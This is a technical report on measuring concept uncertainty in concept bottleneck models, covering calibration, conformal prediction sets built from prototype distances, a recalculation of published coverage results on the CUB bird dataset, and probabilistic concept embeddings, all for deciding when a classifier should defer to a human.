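# Measuring concept uncertainty in concept bottleneck models and using it to decide when to defer

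## How concept bottleneck models work and what concept uncertainty is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a list of named, human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A CBM for birds might predict "black wings", "hooked beak" and "black legs" from a photograph, and then use these concepts to predict the species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The design is attractive because a person can read the concepts to see what a prediction is based on, and correct any that are wrong. Interest has grown quickly since then, and Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on such models in *What's in the Bottle?*.

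All of this depends on the concepts being right, and sometimes the input does not settle them. For example, if long grass hides a crow's legs in a photograph, a birder asked whether the legs are black could say that she can't see them, or that they presumably are because crows have black legs, but a CBM has to return a number. Concept uncertainty is any score of how unsure the model is about a concept, and label uncertainty is a score of how unsure it is about the final prediction. A system can use either score to decide when to abstain (give no answer) or defer (pass the question to a human or another system).

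### The two stages

The concept predictor g maps the photograph x to K concept probabilities, ĉ = g(x), each between 0 and 1. The label predictor f maps these to a label, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). Usually g is a large image network and f is much simpler, often a single linear layer whose weights a person can inspect. For the crow in the grass, g might return 0.97 for "black wings" and 0.5 for "black legs". The design assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the label. Knab and colleagues note that this assumption fails whenever the concept list is incomplete.

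Designers also choose whether f receives the concept probabilities, as in a soft CBM, or only zeros and ones, as in a hard CBM. The true values are unknown at prediction time, so in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez have the hard model average f's output over the possible concept vectors, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the other concepts are known, the legs have a 0.5 probability of being black, and f gives "crow" a probability of 0.9 if they are black and 0.3 if they are not. The hard model then returns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. A soft model whose f is a logistic regression with the same two end points returns 0.66, because it puts 0.5 into the formula as though the legs were half black. Its f receives the 0.5 as an ordinary input feature and need not treat it as a probability.

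### Three ways to train, and what they do to a score

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what f learns from and in whether label errors can reshape g.

*Independent* training fits g on images and concept labels, and separately fits f on the true concept labels and the species. The leg score then estimates only the leg label. But f is fitted only to zeros and ones, so a score of 0.5 is unlike any input it was trained on.

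*Sequential* training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f on g's outputs. g still learns its scores from concept labels alone, but f adapts to patterns in those scores, such as the leg score tending to be near 0.5 for species that live in tall grass.

*Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where L_Y is the label loss, L_C is the concept loss and λ is the weight on the concepts. Because the label loss also affects g, the leg score drifts towards whatever helps predict the species. Joint training approaches ordinary black-box training as λ goes to zero and sequential training as λ goes to infinity.

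On the bird task, the independent, sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues misclassified 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of test images, against 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. The joint model used a λ of only 0.01. Its concept error was 3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two concept models, so we cannot tell from concept accuracy alone that the scores might have changed their meaning.

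The difference shows under intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept value with one that a human supplies and recomputing the label. If someone who saw the crow fly up reports black legs, the leg score rises from 0.5 to 1, and the hard model's output above rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Koh and colleagues found that interventions helped the independent model more than the other two. In their sequential and joint bird models, f read logits, the unbounded raw scores that g produces before converting them into probabilities. A logit has no natural value for "certainly present", so they used the 95th percentile over the training data. When they fed probabilities to the joint model instead, interventions worked better, but its error without intervention rose to 22.4%.

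A person who intervenes on a model's concepts may also be unsure whether a concept is present. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people intervene with a probability instead of a yes or no. Models trained only on labels without uncertainty lost much of the benefit of intervention, even when the simulated uncertainty was low.

These differences arise from leakage, which is label information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts mean. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A concept predictor can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. A label predictor that compares the two scores can then tell cats from dogs, even though the concepts themselves do not distinguish them. If a person correctly sets "fur" to 1, this signal disappears,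 and accuracy can fall. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines task leakage as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the score for concept i shares more information with the label than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts is defined the same way, with another concept Cⱼ in place of Y.

Sequential training does not rule out leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy from two concept scores that should have allowed only 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list lacks information required for the task, some leakage is necessary for a model to be accurate and still respond well to intervention. That may be right for accuracy, but leakage is a problem for anyone who reads the scores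 as uncertainty. A leg score of 0.5 where one expected 0.8 may reflect the species rather than any doubt about the legs.

### What a concept probability of 0.5 can mean

We ignore leakage here and assume that g learns only from concept labels, with the usual binary cross-entropy loss. For a group of training images that g cannot distinguish, of which a share q are labelled "present", the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is lowest when g returns p = q. So an output of 0.5 ought to mean that the concept is labelled "present" in about half of the images like this one, but quite different situations can produce that output.

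The concept predictor g may return 0.5 for "black legs" for several reasons. Grass may hide the legs, and half of the birds of this shape in the region may have black ones. The legs may be visible but dark grey, on the border of what people call black. The picture may be clear, but annotators may disagree about words. Koh and colleagues mention birds whose belly some crowdworkers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. Or the photograph may come from an infrared camera at night. If the training set had no such photographs, the 0.5 is arbitrary, and a second network trained from a different random start might return 0.95.

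Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, say they were, to their knowledge, the first to treat ambiguous concepts as a problem for CBMs. Their model outputs a separate uncertainty value with each concept probability. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that a single probability mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which call for different responses.

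Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. The hidden legs, the borderline grey and the red-or-rufous belly are examples. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it, as a few thousand labelled night photographs would for the infrared picture. The boundary between the two depends on what is held fixed. A second photograph of the same crow from another angle would resolve the uncertainty about its legs, and a stricter guide for annotators would resolve many disagreements over colour words, even though more photographs and labels of the same kind would not help with either.

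One standard way to estimate the two parts is to train several concept predictors separately and compare them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply it to single concepts. Let p_m be the probability from predictor m, p̄ the average over predictors, and H the binary entropy, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at either end. Then

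total H(p̄) = aleatoric part (the average of H(p_m)) + epistemic part (the remainder).

If four predictors all return 0.5 for the legs, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If two return 0.95 and two return 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic. The method detects epistemic uncertainty only where the predictors disagree, so four networks that make the same mistake will show hardly any.

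### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the concepts to which a calibrated model gives 0.8, about 80% are present. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. One sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of concepts actually present, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With 100 invented leg predictions:

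| Predictions in bin | Average probability | Share with black legs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. The calculation for the final label is the same, except that it uses the probability of the top label instead of the concept probability, and the share of correct labels instead of the share of examples where the concept is present.

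A concept predictor can have a low ECE and still be useless. In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, there is on average about one present concept for every nine absent ones, so a predictor that returned 0.1 for every concept in every photograph would have a low ECE. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also point out that a model can be well calibrated on the label while its concept detections are spurious.

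Training choices can also spoil calibration. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by each concept's imbalance to stop the model from answering "absent" everywhere. If a concept is present in a fraction q of similar images, and a "present" label counts nine times as much as an "absent" one, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is p = 9q / (9q + 1 − q). For a concept present in 10% of similar images, p is 0.5, so a prediction of 0.5 can reflect the loss weighting rather than any ambiguity in the photograph.

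### Answering only some of the inputs

A system that may abstain needs different measures. The answer rate is the share of inputs the system answers itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. Suppose a CBM labels ten photographs, and we rank them from least to most uncertain. The first five labels are right, the sixth is wrong, the seventh and eighth are right, and the last two are wrong.

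- If the system answers all ten, its selective accuracy is 70%.
- If it answers the eight least uncertain, the figure is 88% (seven of eight).
- If it answers only five, it is 100%.

The accuracy–coverage curve plots selective accuracy against answer rate for every possible cut-off. With a perfect ordering, all three mistakes would come last, and the curve would stay at 100% up to an answer rate of 70%. Here it is at 86% at that point. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, splits the gap between the actual and perfect curves into five sources of error and explains why calibration alone cannot repair a bad ordering. For example, passing every score through the same increasing function can bring the ECE to zero, but it leaves the photographs in the same order and so does not change the curve. For deferral, ordering matters more than calibration,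 at least when the cut-off is chosen using held-out data rather than by taking the probabilities at face value. The same curve can be drawn for a single concept, with a system that answers about the wings and leaves the legs open.

Many papers call the answer rate "coverage". In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of one, coverage is the share of all inputs whose set contains the true label, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025). Coverage of 90% can therefore mean that the system answers nine inputs in ten, at any accuracy, or that nine sets in ten contain the right species, though a set might list a dozen. This report calls the first "answer rate" and the second "conformal coverage".

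### The CUB dataset and its shared labels

The standard visual benchmark for CBMs is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) splits them into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a birding expert labelled 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and rated each judgement as a guess, probable or definite, or marked the part as not visible.

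Koh and colleagues found these annotations too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped the attributes present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112. CBM evaluations generally use this version, in which all images of a species have the same concept labels.

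The crow in the grass therefore has the training label "black legs: present", although the photograph shows no legs. The loss for that label is −ln p, which is 0.69 if g returns 0.5 and 0.01 if it returns 0.99. Training therefore pushes g towards a confident answer, which it can reach by recognising the crow from its head and wings. Kim and colleagues add that random cropping during training creates more such cases, since a crop can cut off a part while its label stays. Koh and colleagues did use the visibility marks when they simulated interventions, setting the corrected value of every hidden concept to 0, so the crow's legs count as present in training but absent in the correction.

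Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the shared labels agree with the original ones on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the judgements that annotators called definite raises agreement to just 84% or so, while discarding nearly half of the pairs, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement. In roughly 64% of the conflicts, the annotator marked a concept as present that the species label gives as absent, as can happen with a less common plumage, so hidden parts do not explain all of it either.

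Saralajew and colleagues argue that a concept predictor that followed the evidence in each image would match the shared labels about 82% of the time. The joint CBM they trained reached 95%, and they argue that the extra accuracy can only come from cues to the species. The 82% is a rough figure for what visible evidence supports, since a single worker's marks contain errors, but the gap between it and 95% is large.

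Shared labels change what g learns to predict, which affects its concept uncertainty. The species determines the leg label, so a model that is confident the bird is a crow can be equally confident about its legs, even when tall grass hides them. An ECE computed against the same labels also counts a prediction of 0.5 for hidden legs as an error. The original per-image annotations avoid this problem but are noisier. Collins and colleagues collected new labels for CUB images, released as CUB-S, in which people gave a probability for each possible value of a concept, so the label for hidden legs can be between 0 and 1.

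## Distance to class prototypes

A concept predictor returns one probability per concept, but deciding whether to name the species requires a single score for the label. Zhang and colleagues compute this score by comparing the concept probabilities with a short description of each class. Their class-level prototype classifier replaces only the label predictor f. The concept predictor g is still an ordinary image network, which they train first and then freeze, as in sequential training.

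The description of a class is its prototype, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per concept. A crow's prototype might have a 1 for "black wings" and "black legs" and a 0 for "red belly". The classifier measures how far the concept probabilities ĉ are from each prototype p_j by adding up the differences:

d(ĉ, p_j) = |ĉ₁ − p_j1| + |ĉ₂ − p_j2| + … + |ĉ_K − p_jK|

This sum is the L1, or Manhattan, distance. The class with the smallest distance becomes the predicted label, and that distance serves as the label uncertainty. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* uses "prototype" differently, to mean an image part that illustrates a single concept.

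### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the distance with eight concepts and the prototype of the closest class:

| Concept | Prototype | Concept probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| c₂ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c₄ | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| c₅ | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| c₆ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c₇ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c₈ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | 1.4 |

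The distance of 1.4 can be broken down by concept. More than a third comes from c₇, which this class should lack and for which g's prediction is uncertain. Another 0.3 comes from c₁, which the class should have. Logistic regression, the usual label predictor, doesn't give a breakdown in units of concepts because it multiplies each concept probability by a learned weight.

But the largest term does not always matter most for the label. Suppose a second class has the same prototype except that c₇ is 1. Its distance is also 1.4, since 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. A concept at exactly 0.5 adds 0.5 to every class's distance, so it raises the uncertainty without favouring any label.

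### How training sets the prototypes

During training each prototype entry can take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust it. For an image whose true class is j\*, the main loss is

d(ĉ, p_j\*) − (the average of d(ĉ, p_j) over all other classes)

which pulls the right prototype towards the image and pushes the others away. Zhang and colleagues add two penalties. The sparsity term, λ_s times the sum of all entries, favours prototypes with few ones. The binarization term, λ_b times the sum of p(1 − p) over all entries, is largest when an entry is 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. After training, they round every entry at 0.5.

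It is easiest to see what this loss favours when all concept probabilities are 0 or 1 and the J classes are equally common. Let a be the share of images of class j that show concept k, and b the average share in the other classes. Apart from the binarization term, the loss then depends on the entry p_jk only through

p_jk × [λ_s − (2/J)(a − b)]

so the entry goes to 1 if a − b is greater than λ_s J/2, and to 0 otherwise. A 1 therefore means that the concept is clearly more common in this class than elsewhere, which is not quite the same as a typical member having it. With a small λ_s, a crest that shows in 30% of one species' photographs and 2% of the others' earns a 1. A concept that almost every class shares can get a 0 even in a class that always has it, and every photograph that shows it then pays nearly a full unit of distance.

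On CUB the difference is smaller, because all images of a species have the same concept labels. If g reproduces its training labels, a is close to 0 or 1, and the prototypes largely match the species' labels, without the concepts that nearly all species share. According to slides by Zhang and colleagues, each CUB prototype has on average 22 ones among its 112 concepts.

### From a distance to a set of labels

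Whether a distance of 1.4 is large depends on how far images usually are from the prototype of their true class. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to measure this, and then returns a set of labels instead of one. With the prototype classifier, it works as follows.

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the distance to the prototype of its *true* class. In general, a number that says how badly a label fits an input is called a nonconformity score.
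3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, for example 5%. Sort the n distances and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, return every label whose prototype is within distance q.

The rounding rule in step 3 follows *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026). With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest distance. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its distance to its true class is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 distances. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label.

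This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint distribution. A random split of one collection of photographs satisfies this condition, but calibrating on summer photographs and deploying in winter does not. The argument makes no assumptions about the classifier. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states more generally that the coverage holds for any model, while a more accurate model gives smaller sets.

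The coverage guarantee holds on average over all images, so coverage might be 99% for crows and 70% for a rare warbler. Using a single threshold for all classes makes such differences likely. A single prototype per class is also limiting, because if males of a species are black and females are brown, it cannot be close to both. Zhang and colleagues plan to learn several prototypes per class in future work.

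### What the sets mean for deferral

If the set contains one label, the system can answer. If it contains several, the system can pass the shortlist to a human, perhaps with a question about a concept on which the shortlisted prototypes differ. If it is empty, no class fits well enough, and the natural step is to hand the whole case to a human. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) points out that an empty set must be wrong, since every input has a true label. Such a set means that no prediction is possible at the chosen confidence level.

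A 95% conformal guarantee applies to all prediction sets together, so accuracy on the images the system answers can be lower than 95%. Suppose that out of 100 images, 60 get a single label, five of which are wrong, and the other 40 get longer sets that all contain the true label. Conformal coverage is 95%, but selective accuracy is 55 out of 60, or 92%. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among selected sets can be much lower than the nominal level. For tasks with two classes, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives an error rate for single-label sets and notes that a given conformal predictor cannot achieve some reject rates.

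With prototype distances, an ambiguous image such as a blurred photograph may also well get an empty set, when a shortlist would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues expect such an image to get several labels, but a concept near 0.5 adds about half a unit to the distance from every prototype, which can push all the labels past the threshold q. Two labels can both be within q only if their prototypes differ in at most 2q concepts.

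In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) built a bird classifier that instead predicts a larger set of classes when it is less certain. It assigns each class a few visual features, which it learns without concept labels, and ranks them by how strongly they respond to the image. It scores each class based on how many of the strongest features the class shares with the predicted class. In one example, a Bronzed Cowbird's pale red eye is hard to see, so the feature for red eyes hardly responds and the set expands to several black birds, including the right one.

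### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier with logistic regression on the same concept probabilities, for which the nonconformity score was 1 minus the probability of the label. Besides CUB, they used Derm7pt, which has 2,000 images of skin lesions in five diagnostic categories, and RIVAL10, which has 26,000 images of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. Their slides list 19 concepts for Derm7pt and 18 for RIVAL10, while the paper lists 312 for CUB and 7 for Derm7pt, apparently counting the original annotation categories. They set α to 5% throughout.

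| Dataset and label predictor | Top-1 accuracy | Set accuracy | Average set size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, logistic regression | 76.46% | 92.12% | 1 | 29.5% |
| CUB, prototypes | 76.01% | 94.97% | 1 | 53.3% |
| Derm7pt, logistic regression | 66.33% | 87.34% | 2.15 | 0% |
| Derm7pt, prototypes | 64.81% | 94.43% | 3.38 | 0% |
| RIVAL10, logistic regression | 99.17% | 99.96% | 1 | 5.07% |
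| RIVAL10, prototypes | 98.96% | 99.92% | 1 | 5.37% |

The prototypes here lower top-1 accuracy, the usual accuracy with one label per image, by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is a good result for a label predictor made only of zeros and ones.

On Derm7pt the sets are valid but not very useful, because they contain 3.38 of the five diagnoses on average. Concept accuracy was 88.38%, or about two wrong concepts out of 19 per image, while the average prototype contains only 6.6 ones. Images are therefore often far from the prototype of their own class, and a threshold loose enough to include the correct class for 95% of images also includes many wrong classes. The concept labels may add to the difficulty. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) examines inconsistencies between concepts and labels in this dataset. If two lesions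 have the same concepts but different diagnoses, no label predictor that uses only the concepts can separate them, whatever distance it uses.

### The coverage on CUB is about 44%

On CUB, the prototype classifier returned empty sets for 53.3% of images, which is incompatible with valid 95% conformal coverage. An empty set never contains the true label, so a method with that coverage can return empty sets for at most about 5% of images.

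Zhang and colleagues define set accuracy as the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. Their figure of 94.97% on CUB is possible only if they left out the empty sets. The average set size of exactly 1 suggests the same, since otherwise the non-empty sets would have to average more than two labels. *Multi-View Conformal Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (2024) follows the more common practice of computing coverage over all test examples and listing the share of empty sets separately.

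Zhang and colleagues do not report coverage in that form, but it can be calculated from their numbers. On CUB, coverage is 0.467 × 94.97%, or about 44%, for the prototypes and 0.705 × 92.12%, or about 65%, for logistic regression, against a target of 95%. On RIVAL10 it is 94.6% for the prototypes and 94.9% for logistic regression, so the guarantee holds almost exactly there. If no set has more than one label, coverage on CUB cannot exceed the top-1 accuracy of 76%, which confirms the shortfall.

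We can go further and work out what happened to the images that got an empty set. When a set has exactly one label, it is the top-1 label, so the difference between top-1 accuracy and coverage is the share of images that the classifier rejected although its best guess was right. The following figures, per 100 test images, are calculated from the published percentages and are not in the paper:

| Dataset and label predictor | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Rejected, best guess right | Rejected, best guess wrong |
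|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, logistic regression | 64.9 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| CUB, prototypes | 44.4 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 21.6 |
| RIVAL10, logistic regression | 94.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| RIVAL10, prototypes | 94.6 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

On CUB, the prototype classifier rejected about 90% of its errors and logistic regression about 76%, but the prototype classifier also rejected nearly three times as many correct guesses. Zhang and colleagues interpret its higher reject ratio as greater caution when the concept evidence is poor. We can't tell from these results whether distance is the better score, because any score rejects more errors when the cut-off is stricter. To compare them, one would need the selective accuracy of both at the same answer rate, for example with logistic regression also answering only 46.7% of the images.

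The problem is different on RIVAL10. Both label predictors are right about 99% of the time, so a target of 95% makes them discard correct answers until the miss rate reaches 5%. The predictor's best guess was correct for four out of five rejected images. A smaller α makes more sense when a classifier is more accurate than the target.

### Why the guarantee failed

The most likely explanation is that the calibration images were not exchangeable with the test images. Zhang and colleagues mention that accuracy on CUB is much lower on test images than on training images. If the calibration set contained images on which g had been trained, their concept probabilities would match the labels unusually well, their distances would be too short, and the threshold q would be too low for new photographs. About 95% of the calibration images would then lie within q of their own prototype, but only 44%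 of the test images would.

The paper calls the calibration set "held-out" without stating which images are in it. Holding images out while fitting the prototypes is not enough if g was already trained on them. Logistic regression also falls short on CUB and Derm7pt, which supports this explanation because both label predictors rely on the same concept predictor. The RIVAL10 result is also consistent with it, since concept accuracy is 99.71% on test images and can't be much higher on training images. The published code should show which images the calibration set contains.

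The guarantee can be met on CUB. Norrenbrock and colleagues calibrated on the first ten test images of each species and tested on the rest, which makes the two sets exchangeable by design. All the conformal methods they tried came close to their coverage targets. At a 95% target, the kind of score that Zhang and colleagues used for logistic regression gave sets of 2.41 labels on average, from a classifier with 85.3% top-1 accuracy. The sets that Norrenbrock and colleagues designed, which follow the ranking of features, averaged 9.05 labels at that target but only 1.73 at 90%.

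With proper calibration, at most 5% of the prototype classifier's sets on CUB would be empty, down from 53%. Its best guess is right for 76% of images, so to reach 95% coverage it would have to include the true label as a second or later candidate for at least another 19%. Many of the rejected images would then come with a shortlist. The high reject ratio is therefore a poor guide to how the method would defer in practice.

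### What a large distance can mean

Even with a valid threshold, the distance doesn't distinguish uncertain concepts from concepts that contradict the closest prototype, and the two call for different responses. With eight concepts, as before, if g returns 0.5 for all of them, the distance to every prototype is 8 × 0.5 = 4. If g returns 0 or 1 for all eight but four of those values contradict the closest prototype, the distance to that prototype is also 4. In the first case, the photograph may be too dark, and another photograph or a person who saw the bird could help. In the second, the bird may belong to a species outside the training set, or g may be confidently wrong. A sharper photograph would not help much, and the case should go to an expert.

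Zhang and colleagues use only the total distance, but it splits exactly into two parts, which we can call doubt and mismatch. Doubt is the distance from each concept probability ĉ_k to the nearer of 0 and 1. Mismatch is the rest, and it is above zero only for concepts where ĉ_k rounds to a different value from the prototype's. For instance, if g assigns a probability of 0.8 to a concept that the prototype lacks, the difference of 0.8 consists of 0.2 doubt and 0.6 mismatch.

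| Concept probabilities | Doubt | Mismatch | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example above | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| All eight at 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All eight certain, four contradict the prototype | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Doubt is the same for every class, so only mismatch affects which label is predicted. A system could ask about single concepts when doubt is high and hand over the decision when mismatch is high. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) measures concept uncertainty as ĉ(1 − ĉ). This measure also tells the two cases apart, since its sum over eight concepts is 2 when all are at 0.5 and 0 when all are certain.

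However, this distance does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since hidden legs and an unfamiliar infrared photograph can both make g uncertain. On CUB, the shared labels make g confident even about hidden parts, so a small distance to the crow prototype mainly shows that the bird looks like a crow overall.

Correlated concepts also distort the distance. If a bird sits in deep shade, g may predict about 0.5 for the colour of its wings, back, tail, crown and nape, all for the same reason. Together these five concepts add about 2.5 to the distance, while a single confident mistake about the shape of the beak adds at most 1, even though the beak may be the better clue to the species. The coverage guarantee still holds, because it applies to any nonconformity score, but the system may rank photographs for deferral in the wrong order. Fixing the order requires a model of how concepts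 vary together.

### The noise test

Summing over many concepts makes the label more robust to scattered errors. Zhang and colleagues corrupted between 0% and 50% of the trained models' concept predictions for each test image, moving each chosen probability to a random value on the other side of 0.5. They repeated this 100 times per dataset. The prototype classifier had higher top-1 accuracy than logistic regression on all three datasets, especially at moderate and high noise. They suggest that logistic regression can give a few concepts large weights, so errors in those concepts do more damage, whereas each concept can change a distance in the prototype classifier by at most 1.

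The test chooses the corrupted concepts at random, which suits a method that averages over all of them. Shade, or mistaking one species for another, causes errors in groups of related concepts at once, and these errors may all push the prediction towards the same wrong prototype. The test also measures only label accuracy. Deferral depends more on whether the distance rises enough under noise for the system to reject the images it misclassifies.

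### Which concept to correct first

The distance also suggests an order for interventions. When the classifier has picked the wrong label, Zhang and colleagues rank the concepts by how much a correction should help. Their general formula for the gain from correcting concept k is the sensitivity of the class score to that concept, multiplied by the size of the correction. For the prototype classifier, the sensitivity is always 1 in absolute value, so the gain is just the concept's term in the distance to the *true* class:

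gain_k = |p_j\*k − ĉ_k|

If the class in the worked example were the true one, the order would be c₇, then c₁, then c₆ and c₈. For logistic regression, the gain also includes the concept's weight for the true class. In both cases, the procedure sets concepts one at a time to the values that favour the true class until the predicted label is correct.

Zhang and colleagues counted the corrections this took on misclassified test images. For logistic regression, ranking by gain took fewer corrections than ranking by weight size alone on all three datasets. The prototype classifier needed slightly more corrections than logistic regression with the gain ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low sensitivity that also makes the prototype classifier robust to noise. The formula may also contribute, because it ignores the currently predicted class. If the prototypes of the correct and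 predicted classes both have a 0 at c₇, setting c₇ to 0 shortens both distances equally and doesn't bring the classifier closer to predicting the correct label.

This ranking is useful for debugging, when one knows the true class and wants to find which concept errors led to the wrong prediction. It cannot help a deployed system choose its questions, because the formula requires the true class, which the system is trying to predict. The test also sets each concept to its value in the prototype, not to what a person sees in the photograph, so it does not simulate an expert whose answers can disagree with the prototype.

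### Conformal sets for the concepts themselves

Zhang and colleagues apply conformal prediction only to the label. The resulting shortlist of species shows which concepts would separate them, but has no guarantee about any concept. Bortolotti and colleagues construct sets for both the concepts and the label, in models that derive the label from the concepts by a fixed logical rule. In one of their tasks, the model reads two handwritten digits (the concepts) and returns their sum (the label).

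Their method first builds a conformal set of labels and a separate conformal set for each concept, then removes labels and concept values that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose the label is the sum of two digits, the first digit might be 4 or 5, the second is certainly 5, and the label set contains 9 and 11. The possible sums are 9 and 10, so the method removes the label 11, which no pair produces, and the pair 5 and 5, whose sum is not in the label set. This leaves the label 9 and the digits 4 and 5. If the rule is correct, this step never removes a true combination that was in the original sets, so the overall miss rate is at most the sum of the miss rates allowed for concepts and labels. Bortolotti and colleagues note that the link between concepts and labels that the method relies on may not hold when a model learns its rule from data, as the prototype classifier does.

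The sets are useful for deferral because the system could ask a human to settle any concept whose set contains both "present" and "absent". This is harder with many concepts. To include the whole true concept vector with 95% probability, the basic method divides the 5% of allowed misses equally among the concepts. CUB has 112 concepts, so each gets less than 0.05%, which by the rounding rule above requires at least 2,239 calibration images. With fewer, every concept's set contains both values, and the system would have to ask about all 112. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values, a different measure of the evidence against each candidate.

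## Sampled concept embeddings with anchor points

The prototype distance depends only on the concept probabilities, so for a hidden leg it adds no information to the 0.5 that g outputs. Kim and colleagues changed the concept predictor to return both a probability and a separate uncertainty for each concept. Their probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) maps each concept in a photograph to a cloud of positions in a learned space. The cloud's location gives the probability, and its size gives the uncertainty.

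The idea comes from image matching. In *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding*, Oh, Murphy and colleagues (2018) mapped each image to a probability distribution instead of a point. The distribution for an image of a clear 7 next to a half-hidden digit could then cover the regions for both "17" and "47". In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021) used such distributions to match photographs with captions, and Kim and colleagues adopted the uncertainty measure from that paper.

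### From a photograph to two numbers

ProbCBM's concept predictor has one shared image network and a small module for each concept. The module for "black legs", for example, returns a mean vector μ and a vector of variances σ, each with 16 entries. These define a Gaussian distribution over a 16-dimensional space. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so the 16 coordinates vary independently.

The same space contains two anchor points, z⁺ for "concept present" and z⁻ for "concept absent", whose positions the model learns in training. For a position z sampled from the Gaussian, the probability that the concept is present is

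p(present | z) = s( a × (‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖) )

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, a is a learned positive number, and s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A sample equally far from both anchors gets 0.5, and one closer to z⁺ gets more. The model draws 50 samples and averages their probabilities, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation. The average is the concept probability.

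The concept uncertainty is calculated without samples, as the geometric mean of the variances, (σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ₁₆)^(1/16). The product is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the cloud. Chun and colleagues treat the determinant and the geometric mean as equivalent, and *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) uses the logarithm of the determinant. For any one concept, all three measures rank photographs in the same order, but they space the scores very differently.

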